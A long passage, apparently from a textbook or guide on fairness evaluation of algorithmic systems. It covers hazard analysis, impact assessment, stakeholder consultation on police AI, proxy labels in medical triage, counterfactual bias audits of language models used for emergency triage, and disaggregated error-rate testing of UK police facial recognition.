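Scenarios test particular situations, while hazard analysis searches systematically for ways a process can cause harm. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues presented two hazard analysis methods from safety engineering to 30 practitioners who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviews suggested that the methods could add useful structure but would be hard to adopt because the industry moves fast.

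In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst lists how each step of a process could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiplies the three scores to set priorities. This can rank a severe but rare harm below a minor, common one. Suppose a wrongful eviction scores 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 5 for detection, and a confusing letter scores 2, 8 and 5. The products are 50 and 80, so the office would deal with the letter first. An evaluator concerned with people who cannot recover from a mistake should also rank the failures by severity alone.

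The other method, system theoretic process analysis or STPA, does not score likelihood. The analyst maps who controls what and looks for places where that control could fail. In Office A, the four steps might run as follows:

1. List the losses and hazards. A claimant could lose her home, and the hazard is that the office withholds money from honest people.
2. Draw the lines of control and feedback. The manager sets the threshold, the tool flags claims, and caseworkers stop or release payments. If the appeals team never reports back to the manager, nobody will learn that the threshold is too low.
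3. Identify unsafe actions. A caseworker could stop a payment that should continue, fail to restart one, restart it after the rent is due, or keep it stopped after the missing payslip has arrived.
4. Explain how each could happen. The caseworker may believe that the tool has already checked the documents. Or the vendor may update the tool so that it flags more claims than the staff can review.

Each explanation can suggest a safeguard. The office could, for example, restart payments automatically after seven days unless an investigator renews the stop.

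Rismani and colleagues (2024) used STPA to analyse the sepsis warning, an automatic insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps carried over with some adaptation, but three case studies cannot show whether STPA finds hazards that a simpler method would miss. The result also depends on whom the analyst asks. For the sepsis warning, the lead author met the developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper. The analysis lists four losses: injury or death of infants, lost time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of patient privacy. A parent might have added the distress that a false alarm causes.

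Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback captures social influence poorly. For example, it would be hard to show on such a diagram that someone stopped claiming benefits because she had heard what happened to a neighbour.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding unfairness in a whole process, including steps that don't use AI. Analysts and staff go through each step, rate possible unfairness from "none" to "critical", judge how likely it is and propose changes. In a trial on recruitment at a machinery company and a public university, they found hazards in up to 27 per cent of the process elements. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the remedies were appropriate, but warned that circumstances might prevent some of them. The ratings depend on who takes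 part, because "none" covers differences in treatment that are intentional and justified, and an employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about which differences qualify.

### Who has to answer for the harm

A hazard analysis can identify who could prevent a harm, but it gives nobody the power to make them do it. Impact assessment, a documented examination of whom a system may harm and what will be done about it, is meant to supply that power. Data & Society compared five established kinds, including environmental and privacy assessments, and found ten parts in all of them:

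- a source of legitimacy, such as a law
- an actor who must answer and a forum that can judge the answer
- an event that triggers the assessment
- a time frame
- public access to the documents
- public consultation
- a method
- assessors
- the impacts to measure
- the harms, with a means of redress

The relation between actor and forum matters most for Office A. If the office both assesses and approves its own tool, nobody outside can demand a change. Data & Society finds that many proposals for assessing algorithms have this fault. A forum can also be separate from the office but have no power over it, like a committee whose advice the office may ignore.

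An environmental case from 2014 shows a stronger arrangement, in which the company could not approve its own application. Anadarko Petroleum wanted to build dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who surveyed the land, air, water and wildlife and compared the plan with a smaller project and with building nothing. The Bureau of Land Management published the assessment, took public comments and decided on the permit. Anadarko still chose the assessors, which is a weakness.

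Data & Society also distinguishes impacts from harms. If hiring software has different error rates for men and women, that difference is an impact, which assessors can measure, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. Assessors should identify the harm before they choose which impact to measure, or they may measure whatever is convenient. Some laws require an impact assessment, but an office can carry one out even when no law requires it.

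### Whom to ask, when and on what terms

Office A needs to hear from claimants whom the tool has flagged or could flag, including people who gave up on an appeal. It also needs to hear from caseworkers and the advice workers who help with appeals. Recruiting through the office's own contacts is easy, but it mostly finds people already willing to deal with the office. Advice centres, food banks and tenants' groups can reach others.

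The office should consult the people affected before it signs a contract, while it can still easily refuse the tool, and again when test results arrive and after launch. It should also state in writing whether participants can block the tool, set conditions or only give advice. Advice can be worthwhile if the office must reply to it publicly and everyone knows it isn't binding.

The office pays its staff to attend meetings, so it should pay claimants too, and cover travel, childcare and interpreting. It must first check that a fee will not reduce anyone's benefits. Claimants also need protection, because one who describes a mistake on her form could be investigated. Somebody independent should hold the names and notes, and the office should promise in writing not to use them against anyone.

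| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Experiences that people would not describe in front of others | Participants cannot respond to one another |
| Workshop | Trying out a tool or scenario and finding problems quickly | Confident people can dominate |
| Deliberation | Weighing evidence and agreeing on conditions for use | A group verdict can conceal dissent |
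| Standing panel | Following a system through updates and checking promises | Members may grow close to the institution |

The methods work better together. Private interviews can identify problems to discuss in a later deliberation, and a panel can then check whether the office has kept to the conditions.

### A deliberation on police AI

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day UK workshop in which 30 people assessed 13 uses of AI with racial bias in mind. Fifteen came from the police, 11 were community representatives and four were academics. About half belonged to minority ethnic communities. The participants worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled at midday.

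For each use, the groups read a sheet with a real example, the intended goals and the known risks. They then rated the use as low risk, medium risk (acceptable only in a specific context and with rigorous checks) or unacceptable, and wrote down their reasons. Not every group rated every use.

| Use of AI | Groups' ratings |
|---|---|
| Predicting a person's risk of reoffending | 4 unacceptable |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 3 unacceptable, 2 medium |
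| Predicting who will become a victim | 2 unacceptable, 3 medium |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 unacceptable, 3 medium, 1 low |
| Recruiting officers | All medium |
| Live facial recognition | 3 medium |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 3 medium |
| Reviewing body-worn camera footage for misconduct | 4 medium, 1 between medium and low |
| Classifying and summarising incident reports | 2 medium, 1 low |
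| Bias-auditing dashboards | 2 medium, 2 low |
| Summarising community feedback | 2 medium, 3 low |
| Virtual assistant for the public | 2 medium, 3 low |
| Analysing public sentiment | 1 medium, 4 low |

Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected three uses outright. These were the only three with an average rating above medium, but only the prediction of reoffending was unacceptable to every group that rated it. Participants objected to the very idea of predicting reoffending. Arrest records reflect whom the police arrest, and participants doubted that a score would prevent any crime. They suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work.

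When discussing hotspot mapping, participants accepted that police need to plan where to send officers, but objected to relying on arrest data and to treating more arrests as a goal. They would accept live facial recognition for serious crimes but not for minor ones, and wanted checks on who was on the watchlist. A test of face matching alone would not cover the watchlist.

The groups disagreed most sharply about transcription and translation. The group that rated it low risk focused on data security, training and compliance with existing rules. The group that found it unacceptable feared that the software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, and that cultural misunderstandings would harm Black people in particular. Because the groups had different concerns, an evaluator would learn more from their reasons than from their ratings.

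Because every group also included police, the ratings cannot show what the community representatives would have decided on their own. Police participants outnumbered them, and some of the representatives needed encouragement at first because they felt they lacked technical expertise. Many police participants knew no more about AI but spoke up more readily. All groups also considered the uses in the same order, so tiredness or earlier discussions may have affected later ratings.

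Most participants came through networks connected to the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce racial disparities in policing. The programme's staff also suggested some of the uses. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that this left out people who regard any engagement with the police as a mistake. They also declare a possible conflict of interest, because one author's time was funded through a contractor role with London's Metropolitan Police. This matters most for live facial recognition, since their discussion of it centres on that force's system. No police force or funder reviewed the paper before submission or had the right to approve it.

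In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition when a study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people. A medium rating that participants gave on the assumption that police would check for bias does not support using a system that fails the check.

### Letting people try the tool

An information sheet limits discussion to what its writer thought to include. For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) instead built a working crime map for Milwaukee and gave it to 39 community members, 14 people with technical backgrounds and seven law enforcement officers. Participants could change the settings, which moved the hotspots. They decided where to send patrol cars and were then interviewed.

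Some community members questioned the map's purpose. One thought police might go where they could make the most money instead of where they could control crime. Others appreciated the map and said it could help them choose a home or a school district. Technical participants pointed out how much an analyst's choices affect the result. Officers wanted district boundaries and links between different crimes, which the map did not show.

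None of the seven officers changed the default settings, while many of the other participants experimented with them. Haque and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one sees. The officers also spent a long time comparing the map with what they knew of the streets, so they may have found it good enough. Seven people are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, an evaluator should test the default map with particular care, since it may be the only one officers use.

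The community members were not representative of Milwaukee. Almost half of all participants were between 18 and 21. But the community members' comments show that people without technical training can criticise a system's purpose, which an accuracy test does not examine.

### When participation is only for show

Institutions can use participation as cover for a decision they have already made. Data & Society warns that consultation can become a "hollow requirement" when rules demand it without a stated purpose. Jorgensen and colleagues worry about misuse of their own study, which they say would include citing it as support for adopting a technology or as proof that communities have been consulted.

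Readers can compare dates to check whether claimants were consulted before the office bought the tool. If the office signed the contract in March and met claimants in May, the claimants had no say in whether to buy it. They may still have changed how the office uses the tool, for example by getting the letter translated, and the office should claim credit only for that change.

Another objection is that a few people cannot speak for a whole group. Eleven community representatives can point out a hazard that everyone else has missed, because one good example is enough to establish it. But finding out how many Black people in Britain would accept facial recognition would take a survey with a suitable sample. An evaluator should therefore report what particular participants said and how she recruited them, and avoid phrases such as "the community's view".

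Groups also disagree with each other, and average ratings can hide this disagreement. Jorgensen and colleagues convert the ratings to numbers, with 1 for low risk, 3 for medium and 5 for unacceptable. Recruitment and transcription both average 3, although every rating for recruitment was medium and the ratings for transcription covered the whole scale. When one group predicts a serious harm that the others have not considered, the evaluator should investigate the prediction, even if that group is heavily outnumbered.

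### What to keep on record

A good record of participation lets an outsider judge how much influence people had. It lists whom the office invited and through which contacts, as well as who refused and their reasons, if they were willing to give them. It includes the fees, the conflicts of interest and the material participants saw. It shows when each meeting took place relative to the decisions to buy, test and launch the system. For every objection, it shows what the office changed or explains why it changed nothing. Dissenting opinions stay in the participants' own words unless this would identify someone.

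Protecting participants' privacy can make the record less complete. To let people speak freely, Jorgensen and colleagues did not record the discussions, so outsiders can check the findings only against the worksheets. An office can reduce this problem by letting participants correct the written summary before publication.

The record must also treat not building the system as a real option. Chen and Metcalf go further in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions* and would prohibit AI, however accurate, where the stakes are too high, such as in decisions on public benefits. Some groups in the police workshop instead judged AI against the flawed existing process. But Office A should compare the tool with other alternatives as well as its current practice. If many of the flagged claims turn out to lack a payslip, it could send everyone a reminder before the deadline instead of scoring anyone.

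## Choosing what to measure: triage

Once the people affected have told an evaluator which harms matter, she has to decide what to measure. Triage shows how much depends on that decision. It means sorting people by how urgently they need help when there isn't enough help for everyone at once, as emergency departments do with patients and housing agencies do with homeless people. Nobody can observe need directly, so every triage system uses recorded data as a proxy.

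### From a construct to a number

Medical need is a construct, and a hospital might use spending as a proxy for it, since sick people usually cost more to treat. To build a program, developers then pick a label, the recorded value that the program learns to predict, such as each patient's total medical bill for the following year. They also choose a metric for judging the program, such as the average gap between predicted and actual bills. A good result on this metric means that the program predicts bills well, but bills may still be a poor measure of need.

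Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms that people attribute to unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used for it. One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up the wages that arrived within a one-month period starting when the claimant applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose money she was entitled to, even though both payments were recorded correctly.

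*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about generative AI and divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition of that word. Instruments, such as questionnaires and scoring rules, apply the definition, and the measurements are the results. The paper argues that developers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments, which hides the choice of definition inside technical work that few outsiders can follow. If the definition is stated explicitly, a patient who could not criticise a scoring program can still object that its definition of "urgent" ignores pain.

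### A program that predicted cost

Health systems in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the software's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later health records, data that outside researchers rarely get.

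The main sample was insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white. The software used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

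The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends on who gets to see a doctor, so the researchers also looked at test results. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

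To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

### Accurate about the wrong thing

An evaluator who checked the software against its own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The industry judged such products the same way. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used, it measured how well they predicted cost.

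The fault was in using cost to measure need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients' care. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, jobs or childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. They could not tell from their data how much each contributes.

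Better predictions would not have helped, as a simplified example shows. Suppose cost rises in proportion to need, and a person at need level 5 costs $10,000 a year in group A but $7,000 in group B, whose members get less care. The programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000.

| Patient | Need level | Yearly cost | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Group B | 5 | $7,000 | No |
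| Group B | 6 | $8,400 | No |
| Group B | 7 | $9,800 | Yes |

Each level of need costs $2,000 in group A and $1,400 in group B. With a cut-off of $9,000, members of A therefore qualify at a need level of 4.5 (9,000 ÷ 2,000) and members of B at about 6.4 (9,000 ÷ 1,400). This would happen even if the software predicted every bill to the dollar. Lowering the cut-off to $7,000 would admit more people from both groups, at levels 3.5 and 5, but members of B would still have to be 43 per cent needier than members of A to qualify.

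### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each program placed above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
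| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last, but a manager comparing only the first two columns might think any of the three would do.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have overridden the scores, but this made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random enrolment at the same rate within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the reported test. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

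The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

That figure depends on chronic conditions being a good measure of need, but they are also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor have undiagnosed illnesses, so the remaining gap could be larger than it looks. The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and it assumed that these were the neediest. But someone with several well-controlled illnesses may gain less from a nurse's visits than someone with one badly managed illness. Testing the hospital's assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, and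 none of the three labels provides that comparison.

### Checks on validity

Jacobs and Wallach set out one check of reliability and seven of validity. The table applies them to cost as a measure of medical need.

| Check | Question | Result for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measurement stay the same if the construct does? | A move to a more expensive hospital can raise the bill without any change in health |
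| Face validity | Does it look plausible? | Yes, because sicker people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover the construct and nothing else? | No, because bills also depend on access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Partly, but ranking by chronic conditions selects many different patients |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also capture something it should not? | Yes, it captures access to care, which differs by race |
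| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it does not include? | Poorly across groups, since Black patients with equal predicted costs have worse test results |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | Doubtful, since known health disparities would lead one to expect more Black patients among those selected |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sick Black patients miss out on extra care |

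One piece of evidence can be relevant to several checks. Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if they do not share the same fault. For example, two crime-risk scores that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree even if arrests are a poor proxy.

Wallach and colleagues add that evaluators must repeat the checks whenever they use a measure in a new context. Cost is a good label when a hospital forecasts next year's budget but a poor one when it chooses patients for extra care. Wallach and colleagues set no cut-off for "sufficiently valid" and ask only for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. This leaves room for disagreement, but a fixed cut-off could not reflect what the measurement is for.

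### Faults in instruments, records and questionnaires

A better label cannot correct measurement errors in the data. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared these readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. When the device showed an apparently safe 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. A triage program that uses the reading will therefore underestimate the urgency of some Black patients' cases.

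Clinical records pose a different problem because they show what staff noticed and when they wrote it down. If developers date the start of sepsis from a doctor's order for treatment, a program may learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness. An alert that arrives after the doctor has acted is useless but can still count as correct. Wong and colleagues (2021) externally validated a sepsis alert that many American hospitals used, testing it outside the developer's own data. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the alert missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while flagging 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. These figures are for patients overall, but staff record less about people they examine less often, so a deployer should check for larger errors among them.

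Questionnaires depend on what people are willing to tell a stranger. The VI-SPDAT is a short interview that many American communities have used to decide which homeless people should get housing first. It asks about topics such as drug use, mental illness and violence, and higher scores mean greater vulnerability. A woman who fears losing her children may deny using drugs, which lowers her score and moves her down the list. A 2019 analysis of several communities by the consultancy C4 Innovations found that people of colour received lower scores than white people. Other researchers found poor test-retest reliability, meaning that scores were not very consistent when people repeated the interview. An evaluator could ask trusted local advocates to repeat some interviews and check whose scores rise.

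### Changing only the description of the patient

Hospitals are now considering language models for emergency triage. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to 5 for stable patients who need no tests or procedures. Researchers can test a model by giving it the same case twice and changing only the patient's stated identity, so that the illness cannot explain any difference in the level it assigns.

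*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way on 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. The researchers added one phrase at a time about race, language, insurance, housing or other circumstances, and told the models to ignore non-clinical information. MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model, changed its triage level in 41 per cent of these comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its level in 16 per cent, and a version of it that the researchers had trained further on triage cases did so in 5 per cent.

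A model that ignored all additions would score perfectly on this test, so the researchers also added real danger signs. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the retrained model chose a more urgent level every time. They also repeated identical cases and excluded one model from the later analysis because its answers to the same case varied too much.

The total number of changes can mislead, because any extra phrase may disturb a model. Adding that a patient spoke English changed the original Qwen model's triage level in 19 per cent of cases, though this gave no information about the illness. Comparing the direction of change for two phrases is more informative. Adding that the patient spoke English made the level more urgent in 5 per cent of cases and less urgent in 14 per cent, while adding that the patient needed an interpreter made it more urgent in 17 per cent and less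 urgent in 9 per cent.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had the same difficulty with gender. They swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital, and the five models they tested changed the triage level in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs. But changing only the name, within the same gender and race, also had an effect. Swaps of this kind, such as replacing one Black woman's name, Keisha, with another, Aaliyah, changed the level that Gemini-3-Flash gave in 18.5 per cent of cases, more than the 11.7 per cent when name and gender changed together.

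The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent level about twice as often as the male version. For chest pain, the female version got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the male version in 10. Nemotron-3-Super, which had the most changes overall, disadvantaged men and women almost equally often.

Another common test did not reveal DeepSeek's bias. Among patients it placed at the same triage level, the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The two results are compatible because the female version fared worse in about 8 per cent of pairs and the male version in about 4 per cent, a difference too small to move the averages much. Doctors also decide whom to admit, and if they admit women less readily than equally ill men, equal admission rates would conceal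 a difference in illness, much as equal costs did in the care management software.

Bias may also run in an unexpected direction. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 205 real cases, each in 12 versions with different combinations of race and sex. GPT-4o-mini assigned Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. The researchers write that white men were consistently the least favoured group, but in their own averages GPT-4o favoured American Indian patients least, and two of the seven models showed no significant differences by race or sex. An evaluator who looked only for disadvantages familiar from human medicine would have missed the largest gap.

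Treating patients as more urgent can harm them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others, without a clinical reason. An unnecessary assessment takes time and can stigmatise the patient.

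A fix that works on one model may not work on another. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender from the cases, Gemini-3-Flash's changes fell from 11.7 to 0.5 per cent, but Nemotron's rose from 43.8 to 63.5 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the changes in four of their five models, whereas Lee and colleagues found that it generally reduced bias in the models they tested. A hospital therefore has to run the test on the exact model and instructions it plans to use, and again after each update.

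### What these tests leave out

Swapping the word for a patient's race in a test case leaves everything else unchanged, including any errors. Suppose a Black patient's oximeter shows 94 per cent when her true oxygen level is 87. The model assigns the same triage level whether the case says "Black" or "white", so it passes the test. In the emergency department, she waits too long because the model relied on the wrong reading, which the test did not check.

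Real patients' identities also affect what enters the notes. A parent who speaks through an interpreter may describe a child's pain in less detail, and a nurse may write less about a man she assumes is drunk. Young and Matthews excluded from their comparison patients who left without being seen, who may include people whom staff ranked too low and kept waiting. They describe their figures as disagreements between two versions of a case and do not claim to have measured harm to patients.

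Comparing the models with nurses does not solve the problem, because nurses make mistakes too. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which staff mistriaged about a third of the most urgent cases. The retrained Qwen model learned partly from levels that nurses had assigned. Its stability when a word changes is useful, but does not show that those levels were right. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) deliberately trained a model to copy human triage decisions, then swapped the patient's gender to look for bias in the humans. This method is only as reliable as the model's copy of those decisions is accurate.

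Like other benchmarks, a swap test can rule a model out, but a model that passes still needs a study in the department. Without seeing the model's triage level, senior clinicians could reassess a sample of patients with a full interpreter, and with a blood test where the oximeter reading is in doubt. The evaluator could then compare the clinicians' levels with the model's for each group, along with how long patients waited and whether the nurse followed the recommendation.

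### When nobody has recorded the group

That comparison requires knowing who belongs to which group. The care management software was biased even though it did not use race. The researchers could detect the bias only because the hospital had recorded how patients described their race or ethnicity. Even then, they counted patients as white if they had not identified with another group, and they could not study people with several racial or ethnic identities.

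Jacobs and Wallach prefer self-reported data and warn that inferring race or gender from other information is likely to cause harm, even when done carefully. Inference also distorts results. Suppose a triage system wrongly delays 10 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. The groups are equal in size, and a program that guesses membership from surnames and addresses is right for 80 per cent of each. If its mistakes are random, the people it places in A have an error rate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 per cent, and those it places in B have a rate of 18 per cent, so the measured gap is six points instead of ten. In practice the mistakes are rarely random. A Black patient in a mostly white suburb, for example, is easier to misclassify and likely to have different access to care, so the true gap may be larger or smaller than a simple correction suggests.

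Inferred group membership can still be useful for checking old records for a large gap between groups, provided the evaluator reports how often the guesses are wrong and never adds them to a person's file. Finding no gap this way is only weak evidence that none exists.

European data protection law prohibits an office from processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act adds a narrow exception, with safeguards, for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people working in or close to the technology industry. The interviewees described legal obstacles as well as competing business priorities and doubts about the quality of demographic data.

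People may have good reasons not to be counted. An undocumented patient may fear that a hospital will share her details with immigration officers, and a gay teenager may not want his parents to see his answer on a form. Others find that no category fits them, or remember research that used their community without benefiting it. An evaluator should make the question optional, explain how the answer will be used, and have someone outside the deploying organisation store the answers separately from case files. She should report people who decline as a separate group instead of assuming that they resemble those who answer, and include any longer waits or higher complaint rates among them in her findings. Where a community does not want its members' data collected, interviews arranged through an organisation it trusts can still show how the system fails them.

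### Questions to ask of any label

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating generative AI, has evaluators write down their assumptions and proxies before they check the validity of their results. For a label, an evaluator can start with these questions:

1. What does the deployer want to know, and would the people affected define it the same way?
2. Who or what produced the recorded value? A blood test, a bill, a nurse's judgement and a patient's answer go wrong in different ways.
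3. Which people with equal need would end up with different values, and why?
4. Who is missing because they never arrived, gave up waiting or refused to answer?
5. Would the value be the same next week, or with another interviewer or device?
6. Is there a second measure that does not share the first one's faults, as blood tests do not share the faults of bills?
7. If the developer switched to another defensible label, who would gain a place and who would lose one?
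8. How will staff and applicants behave once they know that this value decides who gets help?

The seventh question is often the quickest to answer, because a developer who already has the data can retrain the program on a second label and list everyone whose place changes. Caseworkers or clinicians can then read a sample of those people's files and judge which label led to better choices.

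## Testing error rates by group: facial recognition

Once an evaluator has data that measure the right thing, she should count the system's errors separately for each group. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. It suits facial recognition because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so the correct answer is clearer than in triage.

British police use facial recognition in three ways. In a retrospective search, an operator compares a still image, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with photographs of people whom police have arrested. Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. In an officer-initiated search, an officer photographs somebody with a phone to find out who they are. The software scores how similar two faces are and reports pairs that score above a threshold. It can fail to find somebody whose photograph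 is in the database or report the wrong person.

### Designing the test

Counting errors by group sounds simple, but Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, show how much the result depends on choices that the evaluator makes beforehand. For police software, she could make them in this order:

1. Decide what the test has to establish. An exploratory test looks for gaps that deserve further study. A confirmatory test has to give conclusive evidence, so it needs a clear hypothesis and control over everything else that affects the result.
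2. Choose the groups and their combinations, such as Black women as well as women and Black people. Each combination needs enough people of its own, so a long list of groups soon becomes expensive.
3. Choose photographs like the ones police use. Poor lighting makes it harder for software to detect darker-skinned faces in particular, so a test in good light can hide a gap.
4. Test every stage. Software has to detect a face before it can identify one, and a test that includes only detected faces leaves out the people it failed to see.
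5. Use the deployer's threshold, and also try higher and lower ones in case the deployer changes it.
6. Decide in advance how to count photographs that the software cannot process.

Age, glasses, pose and lighting can all distort a comparison between groups. If the evaluator uses photographs that reflect real conditions, she may not know what caused a gap. If she holds the other factors constant, for example by excluding people with glasses, she learns nothing about those people. Testing many combinations of factors gives the strongest evidence but needs the most data. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory because so few control for everything that matters.

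### Gender Shades and later tests

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and a co-author, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two existing photo collections, so the researchers built their own from the parliamentary websites of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All three programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Follow-up research found that the companies addressed the gaps. One later stopped developing face-analysis systems, and another announced that it would not sell facial recognition to US police.

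Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so the study cannot show how often police software picks the wrong person. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST did test recognition, comparing commercial systems by race, sex, age and country of birth. It found that they missed more true matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but noted that differences in the time between the two photographs might be the cause.

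In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of NeoFace, the system used by London's Metropolitan Police. According to the industry news site ID Tech, the software recognised Black women less often at its default threshold of 0.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. It produced one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. These results apply to one product at particular settings, and a test of another product soon afterwards gave very different results.

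### The Police National Database

UK police forces run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that performs these searches. The laboratory used about ten photographs each of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets and described their own ethnicity. It searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

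When a volunteer's own photograph was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Without a threshold, the software also returns somebody when the right person isn't in the database, so a buyer who saw only this result could overlook the risk of a false match.

The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches without the volunteer's photograph in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one face above the threshold. The table gives this rate at a threshold of 0.8 and the equivalent number of searches per 1,000.

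| Person in the photograph that police search for | False positive identification rate | Searches per 1,000 that return a wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| White man | 0.0% | 0 |
| White woman | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asian man | 5.3% | 53 |
| Asian woman | 3.0% | 30 |
| Black man | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 99 |

Nearly all of the errors in searches for Black people occurred in searches for Black women, while the rate for Black men was lower than for Asian people of either sex. If the laboratory had compared only ethnic groups, it would have reported a problem for Black people in general.

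The threshold matters as much as the group:

| Threshold | Searches that find the right person, all groups | Searches that return a wrong person, white women | Searches that return a wrong person, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
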